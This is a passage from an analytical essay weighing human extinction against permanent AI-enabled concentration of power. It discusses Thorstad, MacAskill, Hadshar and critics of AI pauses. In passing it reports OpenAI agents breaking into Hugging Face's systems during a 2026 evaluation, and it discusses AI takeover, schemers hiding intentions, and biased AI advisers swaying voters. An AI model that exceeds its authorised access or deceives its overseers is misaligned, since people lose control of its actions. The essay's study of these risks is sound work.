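Longtermists, who think the most important effects of what people do now are those on the very distant future, have another reason to put extinction first. Their argument starts from the premise that people have seldom managed to shape the distant future on purpose. Later governments repeal laws, and an empire's subjects go their own way once it falls. Even a terrible regime may leave few traces after several thousand years, so preventing one may do a great deal for the next few generations but almost nothing for the people of the year 10,000. Longtermists say that such effects "wash out".

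If everyone dies in the next ten years, there will still be nobody in the year 10,000, whereas the harm done by a tyranny may fade. Preventing extinction may therefore be one of the very few things people can do now that would have a large and predictable effect on the distant future. This argument depends on how quickly the tyranny's harm fades, not on how bad life under it would be. If the harm halves every century, for example, its total over all time is only twice the harm done in the first century, however long the future lasts.

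People who find this convincing still have reasons for doubt. Their confidence that effects fade is based on a world in which every ruler dies, and dictatorships have often ended with the dictator's death. Advanced AI might remove that limit, for instance by letting a ruler live on as a digital copy. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would probably produce a lot of new technology very quickly. If superintelligence would make the world unrecognisable, the long record of failed attempts to shape the future may also be a poor guide to what people could make permanent afterwards.

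Avoiding extinction may not have a permanent effect either. If people survive this decade but die out fifty years later, the effect of the earlier escape ends with them. A tyranny might become permanent and survival might not last, though it is easy to assume otherwise. The value of avoiding extinction now depends enormously on how long people are likely to survive afterwards.

### Thorstad's objections

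In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century in which humanity survives has the same value, which he calls *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected value of the future:

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

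If the risk of extinction is 20% each century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4), far short of a billion years. If the risk is 0.1%, the average is 999 centuries.

Suppose people could remove this century's risk entirely but could do nothing about later centuries. At 20% risk per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, this one plus the four that people can then expect. Removing the risk makes survival 20 percentage points more likely, and 20% of five is one. At 2% risk, surviving is worth fifty centuries, but removing the risk makes it only two points more likely, and 2% of fifty is also one. So in this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whatever the level of risk, and halving it is worth half a century.

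This result is awkward for people who give high estimates of extinction risk and then appeal to the enormous future that extinction would destroy. If they expect the high risk to continue, they should expect a short future. Their case weakens further when Thorstad compares reductions of the same absolute size, because a one-percentage-point reduction is worth a tenth as much at 20% risk as at 2%.

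Thorstad then changes the assumptions in favour of preventing extinction. He lets the value of each century grow with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, as it might if the population kept expanding. Then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 present centuries if the risk is 0.2%, but only about four and a half if it is 20%. He also considers cutting the risk by a tenth in every century to come, which nobody knows how to do. In the original model, this is worth five-ninths of a century at 20% risk.

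Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's figures. Bostrom's reduction of one in a hundred million is larger than it sounds because it refers to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must fall below about two in a million. This is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 20% that some of the same people accept for the present century. The present generation also can't impose such caution on all later generations.

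He also questions how large the future population will be. Birth rates have fallen below two children per woman in most rich countries, and on one projection only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if such rates spread and persist. He acknowledges that a projection that far ahead is very uncertain. Digital minds might also multiply even if people do not. Still, the number of people Earth could support is a poor estimate of how many will actually live on it.

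Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so he doesn't compare extinction with tyranny, but the three-century tyranny can be added to the simple model. If people accept worthless lives for three centuries to remove this century's 20% risk, the expected value of their future falls from four centuries to about two and a half. If the regime also keeps the risk at zero for all three centuries, the value stays at exactly four, because people leave the tyranny with the same prospects they have now. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the same tyranny was worth accepting for a one-in-three-million reduction in risk. The results differ only because the models make different assumptions about the centuries afterwards.

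The case for preventing extinction could rest only on the people alive today. Thorstad allows that some efforts may be cheap enough to justify this way, and his objections don't affect the estimate of 800 million expected deaths. But Parfit's ranking would then no longer hold. If only the living count, a war that kills 99% of them is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, and the chance of recovery afterwards matters little. Extinction would be the worst outcome because it kills the most people, and a tyranny that ruined billions of lives would differ from it only in degree.

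### A dangerous period that ends

Defenders of the far-future argument usually answer that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that any civilisation might pass through a "time of perils", when it has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to control the means. Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, takes a similar view. If the risk drops to a very low level after this period, surviving the present century makes a very long future possible.

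Thorstad accepts that this would rescue the argument, provided that the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He supposes that the risk is 20% a century until the period ends and works out the value of cutting the present century's risk by a tenth. The results, in centuries of human life at its present value, are as follows:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
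|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving to live a long life, and should spend heavily on safety. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die regardless, and would do better to enjoy the remaining days.

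It is hard to explain why the risk should fall so far and so soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and there will be more of it later, so by their own reasoning the risk might rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail in either about how this would happen. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies grow richer, they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption, so they will spend more on safety. But his model treats consumption as the source of the danger and assumes that societies spend what they should on safety, which they don't seem to do now. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but it would be little use against a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

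Scher and colleagues have a more definite reason to expect the risk to fall, since their halt would last until researchers had learned to align superintelligence. That would remove only one of the dangers. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten, more than half of his one-in-six total. If that risk disappeared and the rest stayed constant, the total would be about 7% a century, and humanity could expect to last about fourteen more centuries. That is much longer than four, but still far too short to make a tyranny of several centuries negligible.

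Bostrom has suggested that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because he thinks it raises too many questions about AI to settle in a paper. Such control would give the clearest reason for the risk to fall quickly and stay low, but it is hard to combine with the claim that people can undo concentrated power. If a single power keeps the risk down, the dangerous period may begin again when that power falls. The future would then be long only if the concentration of power lasted.

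## The case that concentrated power can be as permanent a loss

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord supplied much of the case for putting extinction first, but their definitions of existential catastrophe also cover permanent tyranny, and both described what it might look like. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed a repressive world regime among the dangers. He imagined a stable, intolerant world government, guided by mistaken religious or ethical beliefs, under which people achieve only a tiny part of the good they could have. He thought a small group might set one up if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. His list also included a world government that permanently ends technological progress and prevents revolts through surveillance or mind control.

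Later writers also paired extinction with totalitarianism. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited a book on global catastrophes that had a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan. Bloom, Pace and colleagues give human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as their two examples in *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes every existential catastrophe, extinction included, as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He sorts unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them:

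- In an undesired dystopia, nobody does. Competition between companies or countries, for example, might push everyone into a way of life that none of them would have chosen.
- In an enforced dystopia, only a few people do. North Korea is probably the closest present example, though it covers only one country.
- In a desired dystopia, most people do. They might never notice that their society is doing some terrible wrong.

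The obstacle to escape differs among the three kinds of dystopia. In an enforced dystopia, the subjects want to get out but lack the means. In an undesired dystopia, everyone wants to get out, but nobody can do it alone. In a desired dystopia, nobody is trying to get out. Russell and Hook argued only about the enforced kind, and the history of revolts is a poor guide to a world whose people are content with their rulers.

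Bostrom and Ord made permanence part of the definition of an existential catastrophe, so a regime that falls after two hundred years doesn't count as one. Neither showed that a tyranny would last forever. Someone who prioritizes preventing extinction can therefore accept everything on their lists and reply that real tyrannies don't qualify. To answer that, a critic has to show that AI could produce permanent tyrannies, or that lesser political changes could last just as long. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, has argued for both.

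### Permanent losses short of catastrophe

MacAskill and Guive Assadi argued against Bostrom's rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, published in January 2026. In their main example, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone on Earth with bioweapons, and governments can respond by forming a strong world government. That would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later date.

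Suppose the future without a world government is worth 1. Refusing to form the government gives a 99% chance of that future, or 0.99 on average, while forming it guarantees 0.95, so refusing is better. But a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who follows Bostrom's rule should choose the world government.

To show where the rule goes wrong, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid one, with the subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for taking the action. The overall effect is then:

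(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first part, the existential impact, comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The second, the trajectory impact, comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. For the world government, the two parts are +0.01 and −0.05, which add up to −0.04.

Followers of Bostrom's rule look only at the first part. For that to be safe, according to MacAskill and Assadi, any action that comes close to the best possible overall effect would also have to come nearly as close to the best possible existential impact, at least in the decisions that matter most for the distant future. This would hold if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or very good, and if nothing anyone did could push the future into the range between. They call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is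 most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing Dichotomy and find none of them strong enough. One is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was nearly ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator who ruled the world might learn what is right and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Wealth wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either, because people who already have everything they want for themselves might spend the rest on temples to a favourite god instead of on doing good.

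Another reason is that value might have an upper limit, while badness doesn't seem to have one. If a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoiled Earth would already be almost as good as any future could be, most futures that avoid disaster might be close to the best possible. But MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to imagine a solar system full of beings in agony, and then a version ten times larger, which seems many times worse. Terrible futures would therefore differ enormously, and making one less terrible could matter a great deal. Yet someone who follows Bostrom's rule has no reason to prefer a bleak permanent dictatorship to a sadistic one.

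The remaining reason is that the best way of using resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary ways, so that a future not devoted to it would be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi have no firm view on whether this is true. Even if it is, different groups may control different parts of space and use them differently, so the value of the whole could be anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. Someone unsure whether futures fall into two clusters or are spread out evenly should also expect a good many in the middle.

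The point about divided resources is the strongest of these, but it works only if several groups hold power. If one ruler controls everything, nobody else's share can make up for what that ruler does. Dichotomy is therefore more plausible for the most extreme concentrations of power, though a dictator who cared a little about other people could produce an outcome in between.

### Whether the disagreement is only about words

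One critic replied that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked an unnecessarily strong version of Dichotomy. On a weaker version, most lock-ins that spoil the long-term future would leave it less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so people who follow Bostrom's rule would already be trying to prevent them.

The two sides differ only in wording about a brutal and permanent world dictatorship. Bostrom has counted it as an existential risk since 2002, and both sides want to prevent it, whether they call this reducing existential risk or avoiding a bad lock-in.

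Defenders of Bostrom's rule and the critic disagree about the world government in the bioweapons example. Defenders could call a 5% loss an existential catastrophe, but then almost any lasting political mistake would be one too, and the term would be useless. Otherwise they have to accept the world government or admit that the rule fails here. The critic conceded that there are exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't. The remaining disagreement is factual. It concerns how many of the likely lock-ins would destroy 5% or 50% of the future's value and how many would destroy nearly all of it, and nobody has data on that.

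The critic had a better point about advice. Bostrom called his rule a rule of thumb at best, so a single case in which it fails is a weak objection. It matters more whether people who follow it do better than people who follow something else. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Almost anyone could persuade themselves that their own political cause passes that test. The United States, China and Russia would also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on whose values should outlast them.

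The argument from irreversibility faces a problem whoever is right. If the critic is right, permanent rule by a few is usually a loss on the scale of extinction. If MacAskill and Assadi are right, the comparison should also include milder permanent regimes. Both losses in their example are irreversible, so the principle that irreversible losses come first doesn't help us choose between them.

### Events that could settle the future

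All of this assumes that a regime or its values could last. Longtermists who put extinction first often doubt that, because they think the effects of politics fade over time. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that extinction determines less of the long-run future than they suppose, and that politics may determine more.

If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth has left. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these estimates imply about a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. If it were as good as a human one, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less to the far future than it seems. These figures are guesses, and they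 matter only to someone who cares whether a civilisation exists but not whose it is. Extinction would still be irreversible for humanity.

He also points out that AI systems that took over would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent that for the sake of the far future must think a civilisation run by people would be better. MacAskill sees no good reason to make that judgement but refuse to say whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. Someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects has no far-future reason to prevent AI takeover.

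MacAskill then lists events that could settle the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He thinks many of them are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. Governments might give AGI systems the job of enforcing a constitution for ever. Leaders might stop dying because medicine ends ageing or because they upload their minds. With uploading, he suggests, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might be able to rewrite their own preferences, so a religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt. Settlers might divide up the stars, and if a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims one first could keep it.

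They might also design their successors, which could turn one of Ord's enforced dystopias into a desired one. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers decide what they want. A dictator could then rule subjects who sincerely support the regime, without secret police to watch them. People can be expected to undo a tyranny only if its subjects want to, and these subjects would not.

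Rulers may also be able to change society but never choose to, and MacAskill notes that some of the most important cases of lock-in take this form. Such a regime can be undone only in the weakest of the three senses, that an end is possible. He accepts that a dictator might later give up power or think hard about moral questions, but doubts this is likely. Someone who seizes control of the world is more likely than most people to be sadistic or narcissistic, and never has to listen to an opponent.

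A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, asked what would happen with several undying rulers or institutions whose values conflict. They might go on fighting, and natural selection among them would keep changing the result. MacAskill can reply that a stable balance is possible if defence stays easier than attack. He thinks this is plausible between star systems, but admits that on Earth, periods when defence was easier have always been temporary.

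### The estimate of a third

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the long-run future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. An event that moved the odds to four to one, in either direction, would cut the variance by a little over a third. He is claiming, roughly, that the events of this century will do that much to settle how the future turns out.

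He gives no calculation. The figure rests on several judgements:

- AGI will probably arrive this century. He cites forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus of 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.
- It is more likely than not to bring explosive technological and industrial growth. In his summary he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI, starts within ten years at over one in three.
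- One country or alliance will probably end up far stronger than the rest.
- People in power will try to keep it once they have the means.

He supports the last of these with historical examples, from the crusade against the Cathars in thirteenth-century France to the purges of the Khmer Rouge. Rulers clearly do try, but their success varies. The Cathars had disappeared by 1350, while the Khmer Rouge regime lasted less than four years.

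MacAskill's claim that extinction accounts for so little of the fall in variance also depends on how much the surviving futures differ. If the chance of extinction this century is 5%, and the futures in which people survive are evenly split between excellent and worthless, finding out whether people survive removes only about 5% of the variance. If nine in ten of those futures are excellent, it removes about 31%. So someone who is optimistic about the surviving futures could accept MacAskill's total of a third and think that nearly all of it came from extinction. His low estimate of extinction's share therefore partly depends on rejecting the view that a civilisation which survives will almost always do well.

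The estimate also covers good lock-ins. MacAskill's example is the American Founding Fathers, whose liberal values might last almost indefinitely if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds the new order on them. A fall in variance therefore does not measure the chance of permanent tyranny. *Beyond Existential Risk* claims that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but this does not measure that chance either, because it includes lock-ins that most people would welcome.

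### Losing power without a coup

Rulers could gain permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that is fairly sure of ten years in office and uses them to secure another twenty, then another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule, and people would have to resist while the regime still looked ordinary.

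Rose Hadshar, who works with MacAskill at Forethought, has described how people might miss that point. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagined a United States that still holds elections, but where small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the big technology companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the best handouts, and they go along with this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, control where investment goes and shape much of what the public believes.

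In Hadshar's scenario with the secret council, a president tries and fails to stop the leading AI company from merging with a rival. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the merged firm would control 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. When the president proposes to block the merger, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake America and the economy will collapse. Citizens who ask their AI advisers, usually weaker versions of the two companies' own models, hear persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest.

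After a coup, everyone knows at about the same time that something has gone wrong, which helps strangers act together. Hadshar's story has no such moment, and she doubts that even business leaders could easily tell normal corruption and collusion from a change in which they might lose power for good.

This matters for recovery because people would be losing their means of resistance at the same time. At present, a government that cancelled an election would do itself great harm. But Hadshar expects people to lose the power to strike, and to lose the power to revolt once the military is fully automated. People who recognised the problem only then would still be alive and might all want change, but they would have very little to bargain or fight with.

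Qureshi, who interviewed her, doubted parts of this. Qureshi argued that groups that campaigned for decades to win the vote would surely not give it up, and that many of today's richest people would also lose out if power narrowed further. Hadshar agreed that Americans will probably keep the vote, but she thinks it may stop affecting the decisions that matter. War, unemployment and the rights of AI systems could take up voters' attention, and the winners might have enough money to buy off anyone who could oppose them. As for the rich, she pointed out that existential risk is also bad for elites, and they are divided about that too.

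Hadshar's best evidence comes from the resource curse, the tendency of states that live off oil or minerals to neglect or exploit their citizens. By her rough figures, oil provides about 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, 70% in the Gulf states and 30% in Norway, which is a healthy democracy. Perhaps governments look after people whose taxes they need, in which case a state that lived almost entirely off AI would be in danger of neglecting or exploiting its people. Or perhaps Norway did better because, unlike the others, it was already a democracy when it found oil. Hadshar mentions both explanations, but there are too few cases to tell which is right.

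Gradual change also leaves people more time. Hadshar thinks manual work may become more valuable for a while before machines can do that too, and workers could use those years to demand stronger safeguards. A country that keeps holding elections, even empty ones, also keeps a peaceful way to return to democracy. Mexico's ruling party won every presidential election for seven decades before losing in 2000, though a ruling party might be harder to vote out if AI systems advised most voters.

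Hadshar is sceptical when people claim that a regime would last forever, because she suspects they lack imagination about what might change. She would want to prevent extreme concentration of power even if it lasted only ten years. That is a good reason to care about concentrated power, but it doesn't make it comparable to extinction. To argue that it is, a critic needs MacAskill's stronger claim about permanence, which depends on technology that nobody has yet built.

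## The case that safety measures are themselves the danger

MacAskill and Hadshar fear that a few people will use advanced AI to make their rule permanent. Some critics of AI safety proposals share that fear but expect the danger to come from the rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. A licensing system might leave only licence holders with the strongest AI, or enforcing a worldwide ban might take so much policing that the enforcers end up ruling the world. If the critics are right, people who accept a concentration of power to avoid extinction may be accepting another irreversible loss, permanent rule by a few.

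### Howard on licensing

Jeremy Howard made the argument about licences in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developing the most capable AI models. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

Howard began from the fact that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose AI model will never do harm, any more than they can guarantee it of a pen or a computer. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service, as ChatGPT was for GPT-4. The company's staff keep full access, so they can retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build a successor faster than outsiders could. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard thinks this advantage could destroy society. Outsiders would try to steal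 the models, and ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies or on the licensing board, which would potentially be "the most powerful group in the world". He warned that the effects of such rules might be "impossible to undo".

Much of the concentration Howard fears could happen without licences. OpenAI was already keeping the full GPT-4 model to itself in 2023, and Howard himself describes how companies with the best models use them to build better ones and so pull further ahead. *All Watched Over* (2026) adds that more capable systems have needed ever more computing power, data and electricity, so only a few parties may be able to afford them, and concentrated power could be the "default path". Howard therefore has to show that licensing would make concentration much worse. He has a reasonable case, because newcomers would need permission to compete, and established companies could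 influence the people who grant it.

Howard would rather regulate how people use AI than how they develop it, and he wants to support developers who release their models openly. But open release is irreversible too. Howard thinks governments cannot stop models from spreading because anyone who has a model can copy it at almost no cost, and for the same reason nobody could recall an open model that turned out to be dangerous. Open release would not make everyone equally powerful either, since the owner of a data centre could run thousands of copies of a model when a hobbyist could barely run one.

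Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developing a model includes testing it, which means using it. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were in use in Howard's sense, but a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to them.

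More recently, Howard has criticised Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on similar grounds. In a June 2026 thread reproduced by Willison (2026), he objected that the company was using its best model for its own frontier research and had said it would sabotage others who tried to do the same. Howard wants to open up AI that improves AI to as many people as possible, not slow it down. But he thinks a company that calls for a slowdown should prevent its own staff from using its best model for this work.

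The computer scientist Andy Konwinski shares this worry but proposes a different remedy. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that advanced AI could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and rejects unconditional openness. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with the few companies that increasingly decide who can work at the frontier.

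### Barnett on a pause that has to last

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, was more worried about the people enforcing the rules. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany introduced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close every plant, though some moratoriums do end quickly, such as the one biologists adopted on recombinant DNA research in 1974.

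Barnett expected an AI pause to go the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, particularly one that might be hiding its intentions. Ending the pause would also become more dangerous with time, since developers could suddenly use years of improvements in computing. He then argued that keeping the pause in place would take more and more force:

1. Any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, although the reward for being one is much smaller.
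2. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, prices might be back to their old level in about a decade.
3. Human-level AI might eventually need only about 10²⁴ operations of training, which cost around $1 million in 2023.
4. Better training methods come from small experiments and published ideas. Stopping them would mean monitoring researchers all over the world and punishing what is ordinarily free speech.
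5. Sustaining the pause for more than a few decades would therefore plausibly require a global police state.

Barnett's 10²⁴ is also the upper limit on training in the treaty that Scher and colleagues later proposed. If he is right, someone could one day train a human-level system within that limit, and the treaty would then depend on its ban on research.

He described his conclusion as uncertain and did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. He opposed a long pause because he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak, so he and the supporters of a pause differ mainly over how likely the catastrophe is.

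Barnett's step from a long pause to a police state is the weakest in his argument. He mentions two cases where restrictions have lasted, national bans on human cloning and American nuclear power, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Neither has required a police state. He can answer that cloning people would not make a country rich, whereas AI might.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post, recounts a conversation that supports him on this point, between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor at the AI research group Anima Labs. Antra argued that AI is useful even to someone who keeps it secret, while a weapon of mass destruction does little for its owner unless others know about it. Antra expected people to evade limits on training within three or four years, but thought politics would make the limits almost impossible to lift. Both could happen if the rules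 stayed in law after they stopped working. The supporter came away more wary, but described the conversation as casual and not especially rigorous. If antra is right, the likely result is a failed pause, which could do a lot of damage without producing a permanent tyranny.

Finally, Barnett worried that a police state's effects would outlast the pause. He pointed out that people in eastern Germany still vote for socialist politicians more often than people in the west, decades after reunification. This is mild evidence for lasting harm. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln estimated in 2007 that eastern Germans' views on the role of the state would match those of western Germans within one or two generations. Recovery was slow, but East Germans did remove their government.

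In 2025 Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so he now also has a commercial interest in AI development continuing. The company's essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) argues that people have little control over which technologies arrive. If so, a long pause would probably collapse no matter what its supporters did.

### Belrose's two-part objection

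Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that a pause would be bad whether or not the whole world joined it. Belrose was head of interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, at the non-profit research group EleutherAI. She thought a worldwide pause was unlikely, and that if governments did manage one, the institutions needed to enforce it would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny", which she counts as an existential risk. She did not argue for the claim about tyranny in detail and referred readers to Barnett.

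Most of her essay is about a pause that only some countries join. Researchers who care least about safety would move abroad or work remotely for laboratories there. Chips would keep improving, and if the computing power that a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. Developers could use all of that at once when the pause ended. Belrose feared that AI capabilities would then jump so quickly that one or a few AI systems would gain immense power. She thought that even a pause without a world government could therefore concentrate power.

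Her two cases leave out a pause of a few years that covers the main countries. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity in 2026, thinks a large coalition could probably manage this by controlling computing power. He thinks the coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world, and that those years would be the most valuable ones for safety research. Most of Barnett's argument would not apply to a pause that short.

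In later forum comments, Belrose defended her criticism of the "counting argument" that advanced AI systems will probably scheme against people because so many possible goals would give them a reason to. If her criticism is right, a ban would reduce extinction risk by less, and a smaller risk of tyranny would be enough to outweigh that benefit.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Barnett took his picture of a police state from Nick Bostrom, who had presented it as a possible remedy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. A few people would always want to use one, and today's police forces could not stop them all. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually lead to a discovery that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely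 likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crime and at acting together worldwide.

To show what prevention might involve, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings for computers to interpret. If a computer detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can send a drone or a police unit.

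He did not claim to have shown that the world is vulnerable in this way. He also warned that a despot could use such a system, and that building the means of total control is risky even if nobody intends to use them. As one safeguard, he suggested designing the system to work only with the consent of several independent parties.

Bostrom accepted that strong surveillance and global governance might be worth their dangers, but the argument from irreversibility could support them only against a technology that might kill everyone. His definition of devastation also includes events as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. People could recover from a disaster at that threshold. Accepting a possibly permanent world surveillance state to prevent one risks an irreversible loss to avoid a reversible one, which is the opposite of what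 the argument supports.

According to Carlsmith, Bostrom argued in 2026 that if only the interests of people now alive count, it is usually best to delay AI by a few years at most, because safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives and some of them die each year it is delayed.

### Hanson on rules that spread

The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *AI pause regs look risky*, agrees with Barnett that a "pause" could last a very long time, since researchers do not seem close to a dramatic improvement in controlling AI. His main argument is that the rules would have to spread as AI gets cheaper. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. Today, regulators might need to watch only a few American and Chinese companies. To keep restricting AI of the same power,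 they will soon have to watch many more companies and countries, then ordinary computers as well as specialised chips.

There is no clear line between AI and other software, and regulators tend to extend their reach even when technology stands still. Hanson therefore sees a real risk that an AI agency would come to control most computing. He also considers a rule that covers only the most powerful systems at any given time. If it held those systems back, more and more developers would catch up and become subject to it. He thinks either approach would in effect need a world government, but existing global regulators can do little more than scold and nudge.

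Hanson's figure probably overstates how quickly the rules would have to spread under a halt. He measures the price of using AI while companies compete to improve it, and a halt would stop much of that research. Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual fall in training needs, which compounds to a factor of 243 over five years, compared with 100,000 at Hanson's rate.

Scher and colleagues accept much of his reasoning, though. They write that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Their research ban is partly a response to this problem, and they expect it might have to widen if other ways of building AI began to look promising. Their plan would therefore have to monitor researchers to avoid monitoring everyone's computers.

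Hanson ends by asking how bad and how urgent the danger from powerful AI is, and accepts that a bad enough problem could justify unreliable and damaging remedies.

### Whether an early ban needs less power

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments can avoid most of this by acting soon. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that building a leading AI system now takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a huge amount of electricity, so a ban would not need to be particularly invasive. They accept that in ten years someone might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop, but only if governments allow chips and methods to keep improving until then.

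This is a good reply to Hanson's forecast, but it depends on governments being able to stop the methods from improving, which Carlsmith thinks would be much harder than controlling chips. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a leader who had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. To be highly confident that there were no such projects, a government would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". Because the same ban takes more surveillance every year that governments wait, the argument for an early ban also counts against a late one.

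Carlsmith supports restraint, but his most salient worry is that it might concentrate power. He is less concerned about regulation within a country, where the regulator can be separate from the developers. America's aviation regulator, for example, can certify aircraft without building any, and there is still more than one manufacturer. That separation is much harder to keep between rival countries. An international body judging whether a project was safe would need to see its secrets, and the United States would assume that China was learning them too. The countries might then have to share everything in a joint project, or one of them might enforce the rules alone with overwhelming military power.

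The treaty proposal has a similar difficulty. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in amending it, to keep it flexible. One possible condition for ending the halt is a single AI project under global monitoring. While the halt lasted, the treaty would avoid the monopoly that Ball fears, but it might create one when the halt ended.

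### The claim that the present course is worse

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the treaty's powers, but they think the present course "carries far greater authoritarianism risk". They think a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world, and little would prevent "permanent authoritarian lock-in".

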